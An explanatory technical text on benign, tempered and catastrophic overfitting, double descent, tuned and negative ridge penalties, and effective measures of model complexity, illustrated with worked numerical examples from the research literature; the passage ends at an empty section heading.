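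Bartlett and colleagues express these costs with two effective ranks, which depend only on the eigenvalues left after removing the k largest:

- r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}
- R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s²_{k+1} + s²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Unequal variances lower them, and R_k always lies between r_k and its square. The split point k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. The directions beyond k* are numerous and even enough to act like a ridge penalty. The variance of the minimum-norm fit is σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), up to a constant factor.

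Suppose 100 data points have variance 1 in 5 directions and variance 0.001 in 10,000 others. Since r₄ is only 11 but r₅ is 10,000, k* = 5, the number of strong directions. Then k*/n = 0.05 and n/R = 0.01. With only 200 weak directions, k*/n is unchanged but n/R rises to 0.5, because the 100 label errors are spread over too few directions.

The table sets b = 2, puts all the signal in the strong directions, and varies the number of weak directions. Its last two columns use an approximation that *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) adopted from work in statistical physics. In this approximation, the hidden penalty τ leaves the fit with a share s/(s + τ) of the true coefficient in each direction. The test error is then σ² plus the lost signal, all multiplied by n/(n − the sum of the squared shares).

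| Weak directions | k*/n + n/R | Excess risk from noise | Excess risk from lost signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 1.00σ² | under 0.01% of the signal |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.16σ² | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.05σ² | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.013σ² | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0005σ² | 83% |

Adding weak directions always reduces the damage from noise, but it also raises the hidden penalty, which eventually shrinks the signal too. With a million weak directions, their total variance is 1,000 and r₀ is far above 200, so k* drops to 0. The labels then have almost no effect on the fit.

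### The upper and lower bounds

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, with high probability, label noise adds at most a constant times σ²(k*/n + n/R) to the excess risk, and that on average it adds at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. If k* is more than a certain fraction of n, the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ².

Their upper bound also has a term for the signal, which is a constant times ‖β‖²s₁ times the largest of √(r₀/n), r₀/n and a quantity that depends only on n and the required confidence. Here ‖β‖²s₁ is the largest variance that a signal with coefficients of that norm could have. In the example r₀ is 15, so the multiplier is at least 0.39, while the actual loss in the table is 0.9%. The signal term is therefore quite loose. But the bound needs a term like it, because for any covariance, once r₀ exceeds n by more than a logarithmic factor, there are true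 coefficients that the fit mostly misses with probability at least 1/4.

This explains why exact fitting works poorly when all p features have equal variance. In that case r₀ = p, so the noise is harmless when p is much larger than n, but the signal term is small only when p is much smaller than n.

The theorem assumes that the features are independent, light-tailed variables after a rotation. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this assumption fails even for very wide neural networks whose weights hardly move in training, so the theorem is only suggestive for deep learning. Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, derived a similar sufficient condition for heavy-tailed inputs.

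### Which eigenvalues qualify

Whether benign overfitting is rare or common depends on what stays fixed as the dataset grows. Bartlett and colleagues first kept one infinite-dimensional covariance fixed, with eigenvalues s_k = 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)). Overfitting is then benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Eigenvalues like 1/k² fall too fast to leave enough low-variance directions. Eigenvalues like 1/k have an infinite sum, so the total variance is infinite.

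Even a sequence that qualifies is of little practical use, because the error from noise shrinks so slowly. For β = 2, r_k is about k ln k and R_k is about k(ln k)². Both k*/n and n/R then shrink only like 1/ln n, which is 0.14 for a thousand data points and 0.07 for a million. Halving the error from noise therefore requires squaring the number of data points.

Bartlett and colleagues also considered a finite dimension p that grows with the number of data points n. They took eigenvalues that fall exponentially and added the same small variance ε in all p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp grows more slowly than n, as long as εp isn't exponentially small compared with n. If it were, too many of the falling eigenvalues would be large compared with it and count towards k*. With a thousand data points, a million directions and εp = 1,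 the terms of their bound add up to about 0.01, compared with 0.14 for the fixed covariance.

Barzilai and Shamir give a version that is easier to check. When the signal lies in a few directions and all the weak ones have equal variance, the minimum-ℓ2 fit overfits benignly if T is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than the number of weak directions. In the example, T is 10, n is 100 and there are 10,000 weak directions. Their condition for the minimum-ℓ∞ fit replaces T with T times the number of weak directions. That product is 100,000 here, so the weak variances would have to be more than a thousand times smaller to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ℓ∞ fit may overfit benignly even when the condition fails.

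Whichever norm the interpolator minimises, p must grow faster than n for the harm from fitting noise to vanish. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, considered an ideal interpolator that knows the true coefficients and picks the exact fit with the lowest test error. For a broad range of feature distributions, even that fit has an excess risk of order σ²n/p. If p is always ten times n, the excess risk therefore never goes to zero as n grows.

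### How waves absorb noise

Muthukumar and colleagues use an example from signal processing to explain what happens to the noise. Take n equally spaced points on an interval and use waves as features. A wave that completes k cycles and one that completes k + n cycles have identical values at all n points. Engineers call such waves aliases. With p waves, each wave belongs to a group of p/n aliases that cannot be distinguished using the data.

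With only n waves, an exact fit to pure noise has coefficients whose squares add up to σ² on average. With p waves, the minimum-norm rule divides each coefficient equally among the aliases, and the sum of squares falls to σ²n/p. No exact fit can achieve a lower order of error. But the rule also divides the signal among aliases. If the true function is a constant, a fit with ten aliases per frequency gives the constant only a tenth of its true coefficient and the rest to waves that oscillate rapidly between the data points.

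Unequal variances fix this. If the constant has variance 1 and its nine aliases have variance 0.01 each, the constant keeps 1/1.09, or 92%, of its coefficient. Noise at this frequency also stays concentrated, however, and the fit retains 84% of its variance. Each strong direction therefore adds nearly σ²/n to the variance, which gives the k*/n term in the variance bound.

The minimum-norm rule doesn't choose the strong directions based on the data, so they have to be the right ones in advance. For problems with a few relevant features among many, Muthukumar and colleagues proposed a two-step alternative that first recovers the signal and then fits the remaining noise with small coefficients. Its error has the lowest order possible for an exact fit. Nearly all of its predictive value comes from the first step, and the second adds only a small error from fitting noise.

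### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many exact fits perform somewhere between near-optimal and useless. Mallinar and colleagues sort learning methods by the limit of their average test error as the number of training points n grows. A method is benign if the limit is the best achievable error, and tempered if it is worse than that but still finite. It is catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, if the method ends up no better than guessing.

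Mallinar and colleagues worked out the regimes for kernel machines, which are linear regressions on infinitely many features. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/k^α with α above 1, the squared shares in the formula behind the table add up to about (1 − 1/α)n. The test error therefore tends to ασ², so the overfitting is tempered. Much slower decay gives the narrow benign case of Bartlett and colleagues. Decay faster than any power appears to make overfitting catastrophic, although Mallinar and colleagues proved this only for eigenvalues that fall at least as fast as k^(−ln k).

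How much harm an exact fit does therefore depends heavily on the kernel. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), has α = (d + 1)/d for inputs with d dimensions, so its excess risk is about σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel squares the distance, and its eigenvalues fall much faster. Exact fits with it are catastrophic when the labels are noisy and the dataset grows while the dimension stays fixed. This is compatible with the Gaussian kernel machine giving the best results in the 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, because the digits had few wrong labels and 784 coordinates. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, raising the dimension delayed the point at which the Gaussian kernel's error began to diverge.

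The predicted value ασ² is less reliable than the predicted regime, because the derivation treats the kernel's features as if they were random Gaussian variables. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel's fit approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. The excess risk of that rule is two thirds of σ², while the formula gives σ².

| Method | Fits every label exactly? | Regime |
|---|---|---|
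| Kernel machine with a fixed ridge penalty | No | Benign |
| Neural network with early stopping | No | Benign |
| Nearest neighbours, with the number of neighbours growing like log n | No | Benign |
| Averaging with weights that become infinite at each data point | Yes | Benign |
| One nearest neighbour | Yes | Tempered |
| Laplace kernel, no penalty | Yes | Tempered |
| Neural network trained to an exact fit | Yes | Tempered |
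| Gaussian kernel, no penalty | Yes | Catastrophic |
| Least squares at p = n | Yes | Catastrophic |

The entries for neural networks are based mainly on experiments. Mallinar and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. As they added training data, the error on correctly labelled test images fell towards a limit roughly equal to the share of flipped labels. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the network misclassified about a tenth of new images, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule would. The error also stayed above zero in a much easier task where the right answer was always the same. When they trained networks on photographs of house numbers and stopped at the best moment, the error approached zero despite the noisy labels.

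In a regression version, a network quickly reached nearly the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, it had begun to fit the noise, and its test error rose for the rest of training. These experiments used moderately sized datasets, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on any tasks.

Most proofs of benign overfitting let the dimension grow at least as fast as the data, but Mallinar and colleagues argue that a real task has a fixed dimension. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) makes a related criticism, that the strongest guarantees assume independent features. The objection about dimension is correct for a task on which data can accumulate indefinitely. For a single dataset of fixed size, the difference between tempered and benign overfitting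 can be small. A tempered Laplace kernel in 50 dimensions has an excess risk of only about 2% of σ².

### Classification is more forgiving than regression

A classifier needs only the sign of its prediction to be right, so a minimum-norm fit can classify well even when its regression error is large. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) shows this for Gaussian features with a few strong directions, one of which determines the label. As the number of points grows, the fit can succeed at both tasks or fail at both, and in a regime between the two it classifies almost perfectly while its regression error is no better than that of predicting zero.

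For example, suppose there are 1,000 training points, one direction with variance 1,000 that determines the answer, and ten million other directions with variance 1. The hidden penalty is about 10,000, so the fit keeps only 9% of the signal. In regression, its excess risk is 83% of that from always predicting zero. If the labels are instead +1 or −1, according to the sign of the signal, the shrunken signal is still about eight times as large as the random part of the prediction, so the fit misclassifies only about 4% of new inputs. Flipping a tenth of the training labels at random raises this to about 5%, even though the fit reproduces every flipped label.

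The weak directions shrink both the signal and the noise in the prediction. Classification depends only on the prediction's sign, which is correct as long as the remaining signal exceeds the noise, even if both are tiny.

Muthukumar and colleagues also showed that, given enough weak directions, the support vector machine (the widest-margin classifier) returns exactly the minimum-norm fit to the labels +1 and −1, so the two training methods give the same classifier. For n data points and p independent features of equal variance, they proved that this happens with probability at least 1 − 2/n when p exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, which is about 70,000 features for 1,000 points. In experiments with unequal variances, the two methods also matched well outside the range that the theorem covers.

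### Guarantees for every exact fit at once

The classical guarantees bound the gap between training and test error for every model in a class at once, a technique called uniform convergence. To use it, theorists need to know only that training produces a model in the class. Koehler and colleagues review a series of results, beginning with Nagarajan and Kolter in 2019, in which this technique fails for interpolation. A class big enough to contain exact fits to noisy labels also contains models whose test error is much higher than their training error, and the guarantee has to cover the worst of them.

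Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the guarantee should cover only models with zero training error. Koehler and colleagues proved a norm bound of this kind for Gaussian data. The constant in front of the bound has to be 1 to show that the test error approaches σ², because a bound of 2σ² would leave open whether the fit is benign or tempered.

In a refined version, T replaces the total variance of all the features, so the test error of an exact fit with norm at most B is at most about B²T/n. The strong directions drop out because there are few of them and n data points determine them well. Koehler and colleagues also showed that the norm of the minimum-norm fit is at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/T). Fitting noise makes the norm grow with n, but this doesn't ruin the bound, because the growth cancels exactly when the two results are combined:

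test error ≤ about (σ + ‖β‖√(T/n))².

This goes to σ² if T/n goes to zero. In the example with 10,000 weak directions and σ = ‖β‖ = 1, the bound is 1.73, while the formula behind the table gives a test error of 1.06.

The simple expression leaves out correction factors, which are small only if the number of strong directions is much smaller than n and n is much smaller than R. With 200 weak directions, the expression gives 1.09, although the test error is about 2. The proof also allows a constant as large as 66 in one of these factors. At that value, the guarantee for five strong directions would need more than 20,000 data points, so the result is not a practical way to certify a model.

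The norm-based conditions are slightly broader than those of Bartlett and colleagues. Their signal term grows with the variance of the strong directions, even though higher variance in those directions makes the signal easier to learn.

### Storing noise without expressing it

Information-based bounds have the same problem. They limit the gap between training and test error by how much information the trained model contains about its training data. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* calculates that every exact fit to categorical labels stores label noise equal to n, the number of training points, times the average unpredictability of a label given its input. This is about 2,437 bits in the paper's running example, which has 4,096 training points. An information bound therefore can't fall to zero for any interpolator, and it doesn't help distinguish interpolators that generalise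 well from those that don't.

The paper instead measures how much the prediction at a new input would vary if the model were retrained on fresh data. It calls this the expressed information. All five methods in the running example fit their noisy labels almost perfectly, but they express very different amounts:

| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table plus a majority vote | 0.007 | 0.001 |
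| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The look-up table fits noisy labels exactly because it returns the memorised label for any input it has already seen. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among training examples that have the same value of the one informative feature. New inputs almost never match old ones, so the memorised errors almost never affect its predictions.

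For the minimum-norm fit, the squared-error version of expressed information equals the variance that Bartlett and colleagues bounded with k*/n + n/R. In classification, the paper also uses the measure to choose between models without held-out labels. On 15 real datasets with label noise, this gave 60% less regret than choosing by error on a single held-out set and matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation.

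The rule is less safe in regression, where it works well only if the candidates have similar bias. In the example with weak directions, it would select the fit with a million weak directions. Label noise has almost no effect on that fit's predictions for new data, but the fit loses 83% of the signal.

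## Does a tuned penalty do better than interpolation?

A large model doesn't have to interpolate, because ridge regression can use far more features than data points and still leave some training error. To isolate the effect of exact fitting, an analyst has to compare the minimum-norm fit with ridge regression at its best λ, in models of the same size. Ridge regression can't do worse, because the minimum-norm fit is its limit as λ goes to zero. That leaves open how much the penalty helps and whether the best λ is ever zero.

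### Features with equal variance

If the features are independent and have variance 1, some positive λ always does better than none. Hastie and colleagues show that the best value is γσ²/r², which is γ divided by the SNR. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, their formulas give:

| γ = p/n | Best λ | Excess risk, minimum-norm fit | Excess risk, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 9 | 1.59 |
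| 1.1 | 0.22 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Tuned ridge removes the peak and has a lower excess risk at every γ than predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 5. The penalty helps a lot near the threshold but hardly at all at γ = 10, where the minimum-norm fit already has an implicit penalty of 9.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, explain why the peak vanishes. Along a direction in which the training inputs have singular value d, the expected error of ridge regression is

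[(nλ)² × r²/p + σ²d²] / (d² + nλ)².

The first term is signal lost to shrinkage and the second is noise. Their sum is smallest when nλ = pσ²/r². This value doesn't depend on d, so the same penalty is best for every direction. It gives an error of σ²/(d² + pσ²/r²), which is at most r²/p, the direction's average share of the signal. Without a penalty, the error is σ²/d², which grows without limit as d approaches zero.

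An extra data point can't lower any singular value, so every term shrinks or stays the same as data accumulate. This is the main step in Nakkiran and colleagues' proof of their first theorem, that with the best λ, more data never raises the expected test error. The theorem holds for every n, p and noise level and for any fixed true coefficients. But it assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, a linear relationship between input and output, and noise that doesn't depend on the input.

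In the earlier example with 1,000 features and σ² = 0.01, the unpenalised excess risk was 0.19 with 900 data points, 1.00 with 990 and 0.19 again at about 1,050. The best penalty, nλ = 10 at all three sample sizes, reduces these risks to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. With this penalty the risk falls as data are added, so discarding data would not help.

A second theorem covers models that use only p randomly chosen directions of the D-dimensional inputs. With the best λ for each p, test error never rises as p grows. In the example from Belkin, Hsu and Xu with 40 data points and 100 candidate features, a 38-feature model had a test error of 25.7. By the large-sample formula, tuned ridge reduces that to about 0.93. The model with all 100 features is still the best, but the penalty barely changes its error, which is about 0.66 with it and 0.67 without.

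Nakkiran and colleagues tested cases that the theorems don't cover. They fitted random-feature models to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, first varying the number of features with 500 training images, then varying the number of images with 500 features. In both cases, test error peaked for weakly penalised models but not for models with the best λ. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with a penalty on the squared weights. At the best penalty for each width, test error was "largely monotonic" in network size. No single penalty was best for all widths, so tuning λ once and then enlarging the network may still produce a peak.

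### Where tuning is not enough

Tuned ridge can get worse with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-feature problem to show this. In 98% of cases the first feature is 1, the second is 0 and the label is exactly 1. In the other 2%, the first feature is 0, the second is 1 and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty would be small for the first feature and very large for the second, but ridge applies one λ to both. The expected test error at the best λ is below 8.157 with one data point and above 8.179 with two, a rise of only about 0.3%.

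A more practical exception arises when the features that enter the model first carry most of the signal. In the example where the omitted share of the signal falls as (1 + γ)^(−1.5), with an SNR of 5, the best unpenalised model has 3.5 features per data point and an excess risk of 4.33. Tuned ridge does best at about 1.1 features per data point, with an excess risk of 3.67. Its risk then rises as features are added, because the later ones carry little signal and ridge shrinks useful and useless features alike. Hastie and colleagues conclude that an analyst who penalises properly should choose a model size close to the threshold, where an unpenalised model does worst. The second theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes directions chosen at random, so late ones are as useful as early ones.

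The formula for the best λ also requires r² and σ², which are unknown in practice. Leave-one-out cross-validation chooses λ without them. For each candidate λ, it removes one data point, fits the model to the rest, measures the prediction error at the removed point, and repeats this for every point. Hastie and colleagues show that as n and p grow together, the λ with the lowest average error does as well as the best λ. A shortcut formula gives all n errors for each λ from a single fit.

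### Relatives of the ridge penalty

Early stopping has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty. Along a direction with singular value d, gradient descent that starts from zero learns a fraction 1 − (1 − td²)^k of the unpenalised solution after k steps of size t. Ridge regression learns a fraction d²/(d² + nλ). With nλ = 10 and 100 steps of size 0.001, ridge learns 91% and gradient descent over 99% in a strong direction with d² = 100, while both learn about 1% in a weak direction with d² = 0.1. Weak directions cause the peak, so stopping before gradient descent has learned them removes it. Hastie and colleagues cite a proof by Ali and co-authors that the two methods are tightly linked.

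Averaging several models is loosely related to using a ridge penalty. Simon and colleagues cite a result by Jacot and co-authors that the average of many random-feature models, each with its own random draw, resembles a kernel machine with a larger ridge penalty than the individual models had. A larger penalty can't fully explain the effect of averaging past the threshold, though, because if every model fits the training labels exactly, so does their average. Averaging past the threshold removes the error that comes from the random draw of the features and keeps the exact fit. It also shrank the peak at n = p in experiments by d'Ascoli and colleagues.

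### When the features already supply the penalty

The case for exact fitting starts from data with unequal variances. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used ridge regression with penalty λ to predict each of ten chemical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes, and estimated the error by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, error was clearly lowest at a λ above zero. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest λ tried, and for four others a tiny λ was nearly as good as the best one. They report the same pattern in other genomic datasets.

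Their explanation is the same as for benign overfitting, that weak directions act as a penalty. They also proved an exact version. If an analyst adds q random, irrelevant features with a total variance of W and computes the minimum-norm fit, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with nλ = W as q grows. In a simulation with 64 data points and 50 real features, the best penalty was nλ = 31, and adding about 200 random features with a total variance of 31 gave almost the same error.

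If the irrelevant features have a total variance of 100 instead, they shrink the fit too much, and the best explicit penalty is 31 − 100 = −69. For equal-variance features, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as pσ²/r² minus the penalty that the noise features supply.

More generally, ridge regression behaves as if it had a total penalty τ that solves

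s₁/(s₁ + τ) + … + sₚ/(sₚ + τ) + nλ/τ = n.

With λ = 0, this is the equation for the hidden penalty of the minimum-norm fit. A positive λ raises τ, so when the hidden penalty is already higher than the ideal one, only a negative λ can lower it.

Kobak and colleagues found such a case in a simulation with 64 data points and 1,000 weakly correlated features that all had the same effect on the label, at an SNR of 10. The shared direction had variance 101 and every other direction had variance 1. The best penalty was nλ = −150. This is consistent with the equation for τ, where a penalty of −150 lowers τ from 14.8 to 12.3 and the fit keeps 89% of the signal instead of 87%. But by the matching formula, test error falls only from about 1.26σ² to 1.24σ², so the more useful finding is that positive penalties don't help here. By contrast, when p is below n, some positive penalty always beats none, as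 Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970.

A negative penalty doesn't interpolate either. In the example with one data point, a label of 2 and 100 features equal to 1, setting λ = −1 overshoots the label, predicting 2.02 at the training point. A negative penalty is also risky, because the solution diverges when −nλ equals the square of a singular value. Kobak and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted 2,000 random features to 64 handwritten digits, with the digit's value as the label. Zero was the best penalty that wasn't negative, and about −80 was best overall in 80 of their 100 training sets. The other 20 had a smaller singular value, and their error diverged for some penalties between −100 and 0.

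Whether the best penalty λ is positive depends partly on the direction of the true coefficients. If that direction is random, Hastie and colleagues show that the best λ is above zero for any covariance. It can be zero or negative when the signal lies along high-variance directions, as in their latent-space model, where λ → 0 was best for very large models even with noisy labels. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the asymptotic risk, including for negative penalties. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) describes zero or negative penalties as a feature of certain high-dimensional problems with moderate signal-to-noise ratios.

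Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, also argue for negative penalties, but for nearly the opposite reason. They study small datasets with a fixed, limited set of features, where part of the signal lies in low-variance directions. Ridge multiplies the true coefficient along a direction with variance s by s/(s + λ), so a negative λ enlarges it. With λ = −0.05, the factor is 2 when s = 0.1 and only 1.005 when s = 10. The negative penalty helps relative to a baseline that already shrinks the coefficients too much, and in their synthetic and partly synthetic experiments it helps only under the conditions the theory predicts. The method needs positive variance in every direction of the training data, which rules out p > n, so it offers no support for interpolation.

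### When the best fit goes below the noise

A penalised model can still fit much of the noise. In the equal-variance example at γ = 2, where tuned ridge has λ = 0.4, its training error is about 0.24σ². The best possible predictor would have a training error of about σ², so the tuned model has fitted much of the label noise.

*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) studies when fitting noise is necessary for good prediction in linear regression with random true coefficients. In Simon and colleagues' summary, when noise is low, any method does worse than it could unless it pushes its training error substantially below the noise variance. This is stronger than benign overfitting, in which fitting noise does little harm but brings no benefit.

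Simon and colleagues found that tuned random-feature regression improves with every added feature and every added data point. They tested this with 256 training photographs from CIFAR-10, labelled by whether they show something one can ride. Adding features always helps because each is a new draw from the same distribution, and more draws better approximate the kernel machine with infinitely many features. Hastie and colleagues' features are ordered instead of drawn this way, which is why tuned ridge regression could get worse as their model grew.

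Having shown that the infinite model is best, they asked how closely it should fit. They measured this with the ratio of training error to test error, which is 0 for an exact fit and approaches 1 as the penalty grows. They assumed that the kernel's eigenvalues fall like 1/i^α and the variance of the signal along the matching directions like 1/i^β. As n grows, the best ratio goes to zero if and only if

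relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1)),

where relative noise is σ² divided by the test error that the unpenalised model would have with perfect labels. With α = 1.5 and β = 2, the right-hand side is 0.67, so near-exact fitting is best as long as the noise variance is at most two thirds of that error. If β is below α, the signal has more weight in low-variance directions than the kernel expects, and exact fitting is not optimal at any noise level.

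This condition is less generous than it looks. The error on perfect labels shrinks as data accumulate, so a fixed σ² eventually exceeds any multiple of it, and then a positive penalty wins. The loss from fitting less closely may also be small. The guaranteed loss at α = 1.5 is only about 3% of test error when training error is a quarter of test error. (The actual loss may be larger, as the theorem gives a lower bound.)

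Experiments on real images give good evidence that, for the kernels tested, near-exact fitting works best on clean labels and a penalty works better on noisy ones. Simon and colleagues applied kernel regression to MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using kernels that describe very wide convolutional networks whose weights barely move in training. They varied both the penalty and the amount of added label noise. With the original labels, test error was lowest with almost no penalty on all three datasets. With added noise, it was lowest when the penalty kept the model from interpolating. Estimates of α and β from the data also predicted how test error changed with the closeness of the fit, after one constant was adjusted for each curve. Simon and colleagues considered only penalties of zero or more, but they point out that a negative one would generally be slightly better when the inequality holds strictly.

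### Outliers in the training data

Gross errors in the labels are a harder test than ordinary noise. In Werner's simulations, the largest minimum-norm fits beat four methods designed to resist outliers. These were Huber regression, which counts large prediction errors in proportion to their size instead of their square; Tukey's version, which caps their influence; sparse least trimmed squares, which fits only the half of the data with the smallest prediction errors; and a robust form of boosting.

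The variance formula for the minimum-norm fit gives the expected test error that outliers add at each model size. If 5 of 50 labels are too high by 100, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the outliers add about 1,000p/(49 − p) when the number of features p is below 49, and 50,000/(p − 51) when p is above 51. That is about 114 with 5 features, 690 with 20, 1,020 with 100 and 10 with 5,000. Accordingly, Werner's curves for corrupted labels rise to the peak and then fall, with no first descent.

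Even 10 is a lot, though. In the simulations with normally distributed coefficients, the signal has a variance of about 20, and a fit with 5,000 features recovers about 1% of it. The fit's excess risk is therefore about 30, compared with 20 for predicting zero. A large enough ridge penalty would bring the excess risk back to about 20, but Werner did not include tuned ridge in the comparison. The Huber fits were also at a disadvantage, because they often reached their limit of 100 iterations near the threshold.

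The protection also doesn't hold for larger outliers, because the added error grows with the square of the outlier's size. Werner also ran a version with 200 data points and label errors of 10,000. The curve had the same shape as before, but the errors were far larger. With 4,000 features and a tenth of the labels corrupted, the formula gives an added error above 500,000.

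## Is the number of parameters the right measure of complexity?

Most double descent curves plot test error against the number of parameters, but the textbook U-shaped curve is about complexity, which can be measured in other ways. If complexity stops rising at the interpolation threshold, a second descent past it doesn't have to conflict with the textbook curve. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues this for the methods in the 2019 paper other than neural networks.

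### Trees and boosting

In the 2019 tree experiment, the horizontal axis shows the number of leaves in one tree up to the peak and the number of trees in an average after it. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment on 10,000 MNIST images and varied leaves and trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shape or an L-shape as the trees gained leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, test error fell and then levelled off as they added trees. Double descent appeared only when they grew one tree and then switched to adding others. Switching when the first tree was smaller moved the peak or removed it, and test error could fall a second time in models that never fitted the training data exactly. The boosting experiment could be separated in the same way, into rounds of correction followed by averaging.

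*To Bag is to Prune* (2020) had already called the forest curve an artefact, because extra trees add regularisation, not capacity. In *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, Buschjäger and Morik (2021) argue from a standard learning-theory bound on the test error of an average of models, which depends on the average complexity of the members, not the total. By that measure, a hundred trees with a thousand leaves each are as complex as one such tree.

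One study trained forests of 256 trees on five datasets, allowing each tree between 2 and 16,384 leaves. Test error fell steadily as the trees grew on four datasets, and on the fifth it rose slightly for the largest trees. Single trees overfitted in the classical way on four of the five.

But average complexity didn't predict which models would do well. Forests were more complex than single trees on four datasets, because their trees need more splits to fit the data. Buschjäger and Morik then used an overfitted tree to label slightly altered copies of the training data, and trained a forest on those copies. This forest was the most complex model of all, but its test error still fell steadily. A single tree trained on a good forest's labels was less complex but overfitted.

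The objection to the tree and boosting curves is convincing, because the experimenters chose where to switch from enlarging one model to averaging many. The curves are good evidence that averaging many exact fits works well, but not that the test error of a single tree or boosted model falls again once the model is large enough.

### Least squares on n directions

Random-feature regression is a harder case because there seems to be only one way to add parameters. Curth and colleagues argue that there is a second, hidden in the minimum-norm rule. When p > n, the singular value decomposition of the input matrix is X = UDVᵀ, where U is an n × n rotation, D holds the singular values, and the n columns of V are the principal directions, the directions in feature space along which the training inputs vary.

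Now describe each training input by its n coordinates along the principal directions. These coordinates form a square matrix B = XV = UD, so ordinary least squares on them has n unknowns, n equations and one solution, B⁻¹y. A new input x has coordinates Vᵀx, and the prediction is

(Vᵀx) · B⁻¹y.

The minimum-norm prediction is x · Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Substituting X = BVᵀ turns it into (Vᵀx) · Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹y, which is the same thing.

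A minimum-norm fit with 10,000 data points therefore estimates 10,000 coefficients from the labels, whether it has 10,000 features or 40,000. The extra features change only the principal directions, which depend on the inputs and not on the labels. In the earlier example with training inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the third feature left the fit with two principal directions but made the weaker one much stronger. Curth and colleagues found the same effect with random waves, where adding features strengthened the weaker directions most noticeably.

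They then kept only the k strongest directions and fitted those by least squares. Test error was U-shaped in k when the number of excess features (the raw number minus k) was held fixed, and it fell as they added excess features with k held fixed. Switching from raising k to adding excess features before k reached n moved or removed the peak, and switching back and forth produced several peaks.

This argument is weaker than the one about trees. In ordinary minimum-norm regression, the switch happens automatically at p = n as features are added. Keeping fewer than n directions also discards the weak ones, a form of regularisation that had already removed the peak in experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues. The results confirm that weak directions cause the peak and show that test error can fall again without an exact fit, but they don't show that the peak in unpenalised regression is an artefact.

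### An effective number of parameters

To compare all three methods on one scale, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction at x = s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

Statisticians call such a method a smoother. A tree gives equal weight to the training examples that share a leaf with x and none to the rest, and the weights of a forest are the average of its trees' weights. For a set I₀ of inputs, containing |I₀| of them, the effective number of parameters is

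(n/|I₀|) × Σ‖s(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the inputs in I₀ and ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights at x.

A method that averages the k nearest neighbours gives each a weight of 1/k, so the squared weights sum to 1/k and the effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 training examples, that is 1,000 for ten neighbours and 10,000 for one. For ordinary least squares with p < n, the effective number at the training inputs is exactly p, the actual number of parameters, which is how the measure got its name.

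Past the interpolation threshold, a model's effective number of parameters depends on the inputs at which it is measured. When a linear regression fits every label exactly, its prediction at a training input gives weight 1 to that input's own label and 0 to all the others, so its effective number of parameters there is n, however many features it has. At a new input, the weights can spread over many examples, and how far they spread depends on the model.

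All models that fit the training data exactly make the same predictions at the training inputs, so they have the same in-sample error, which is the error on fresh labels at those inputs. In-sample error therefore can't have a second descent. If the label noise has variance σ², this error averages 2σ², half from the noise in the training labels and half from the noise in the fresh ones. Curth and colleagues note that much of the early statistical literature measured in-sample error, which is another reason statisticians hadn't noticed double descent.

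The effective number of parameters, measured at test inputs, rose up to the peak in test error in all three experiments and never increased after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number instead of the raw parameter count, the models from the second descent moved back to the left and the curves became roughly U-shaped. They made these plots for the task of telling 0 from every other digit, one of the ten yes-or-no problems that make up digit recognition.

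### Same effective number, different test error

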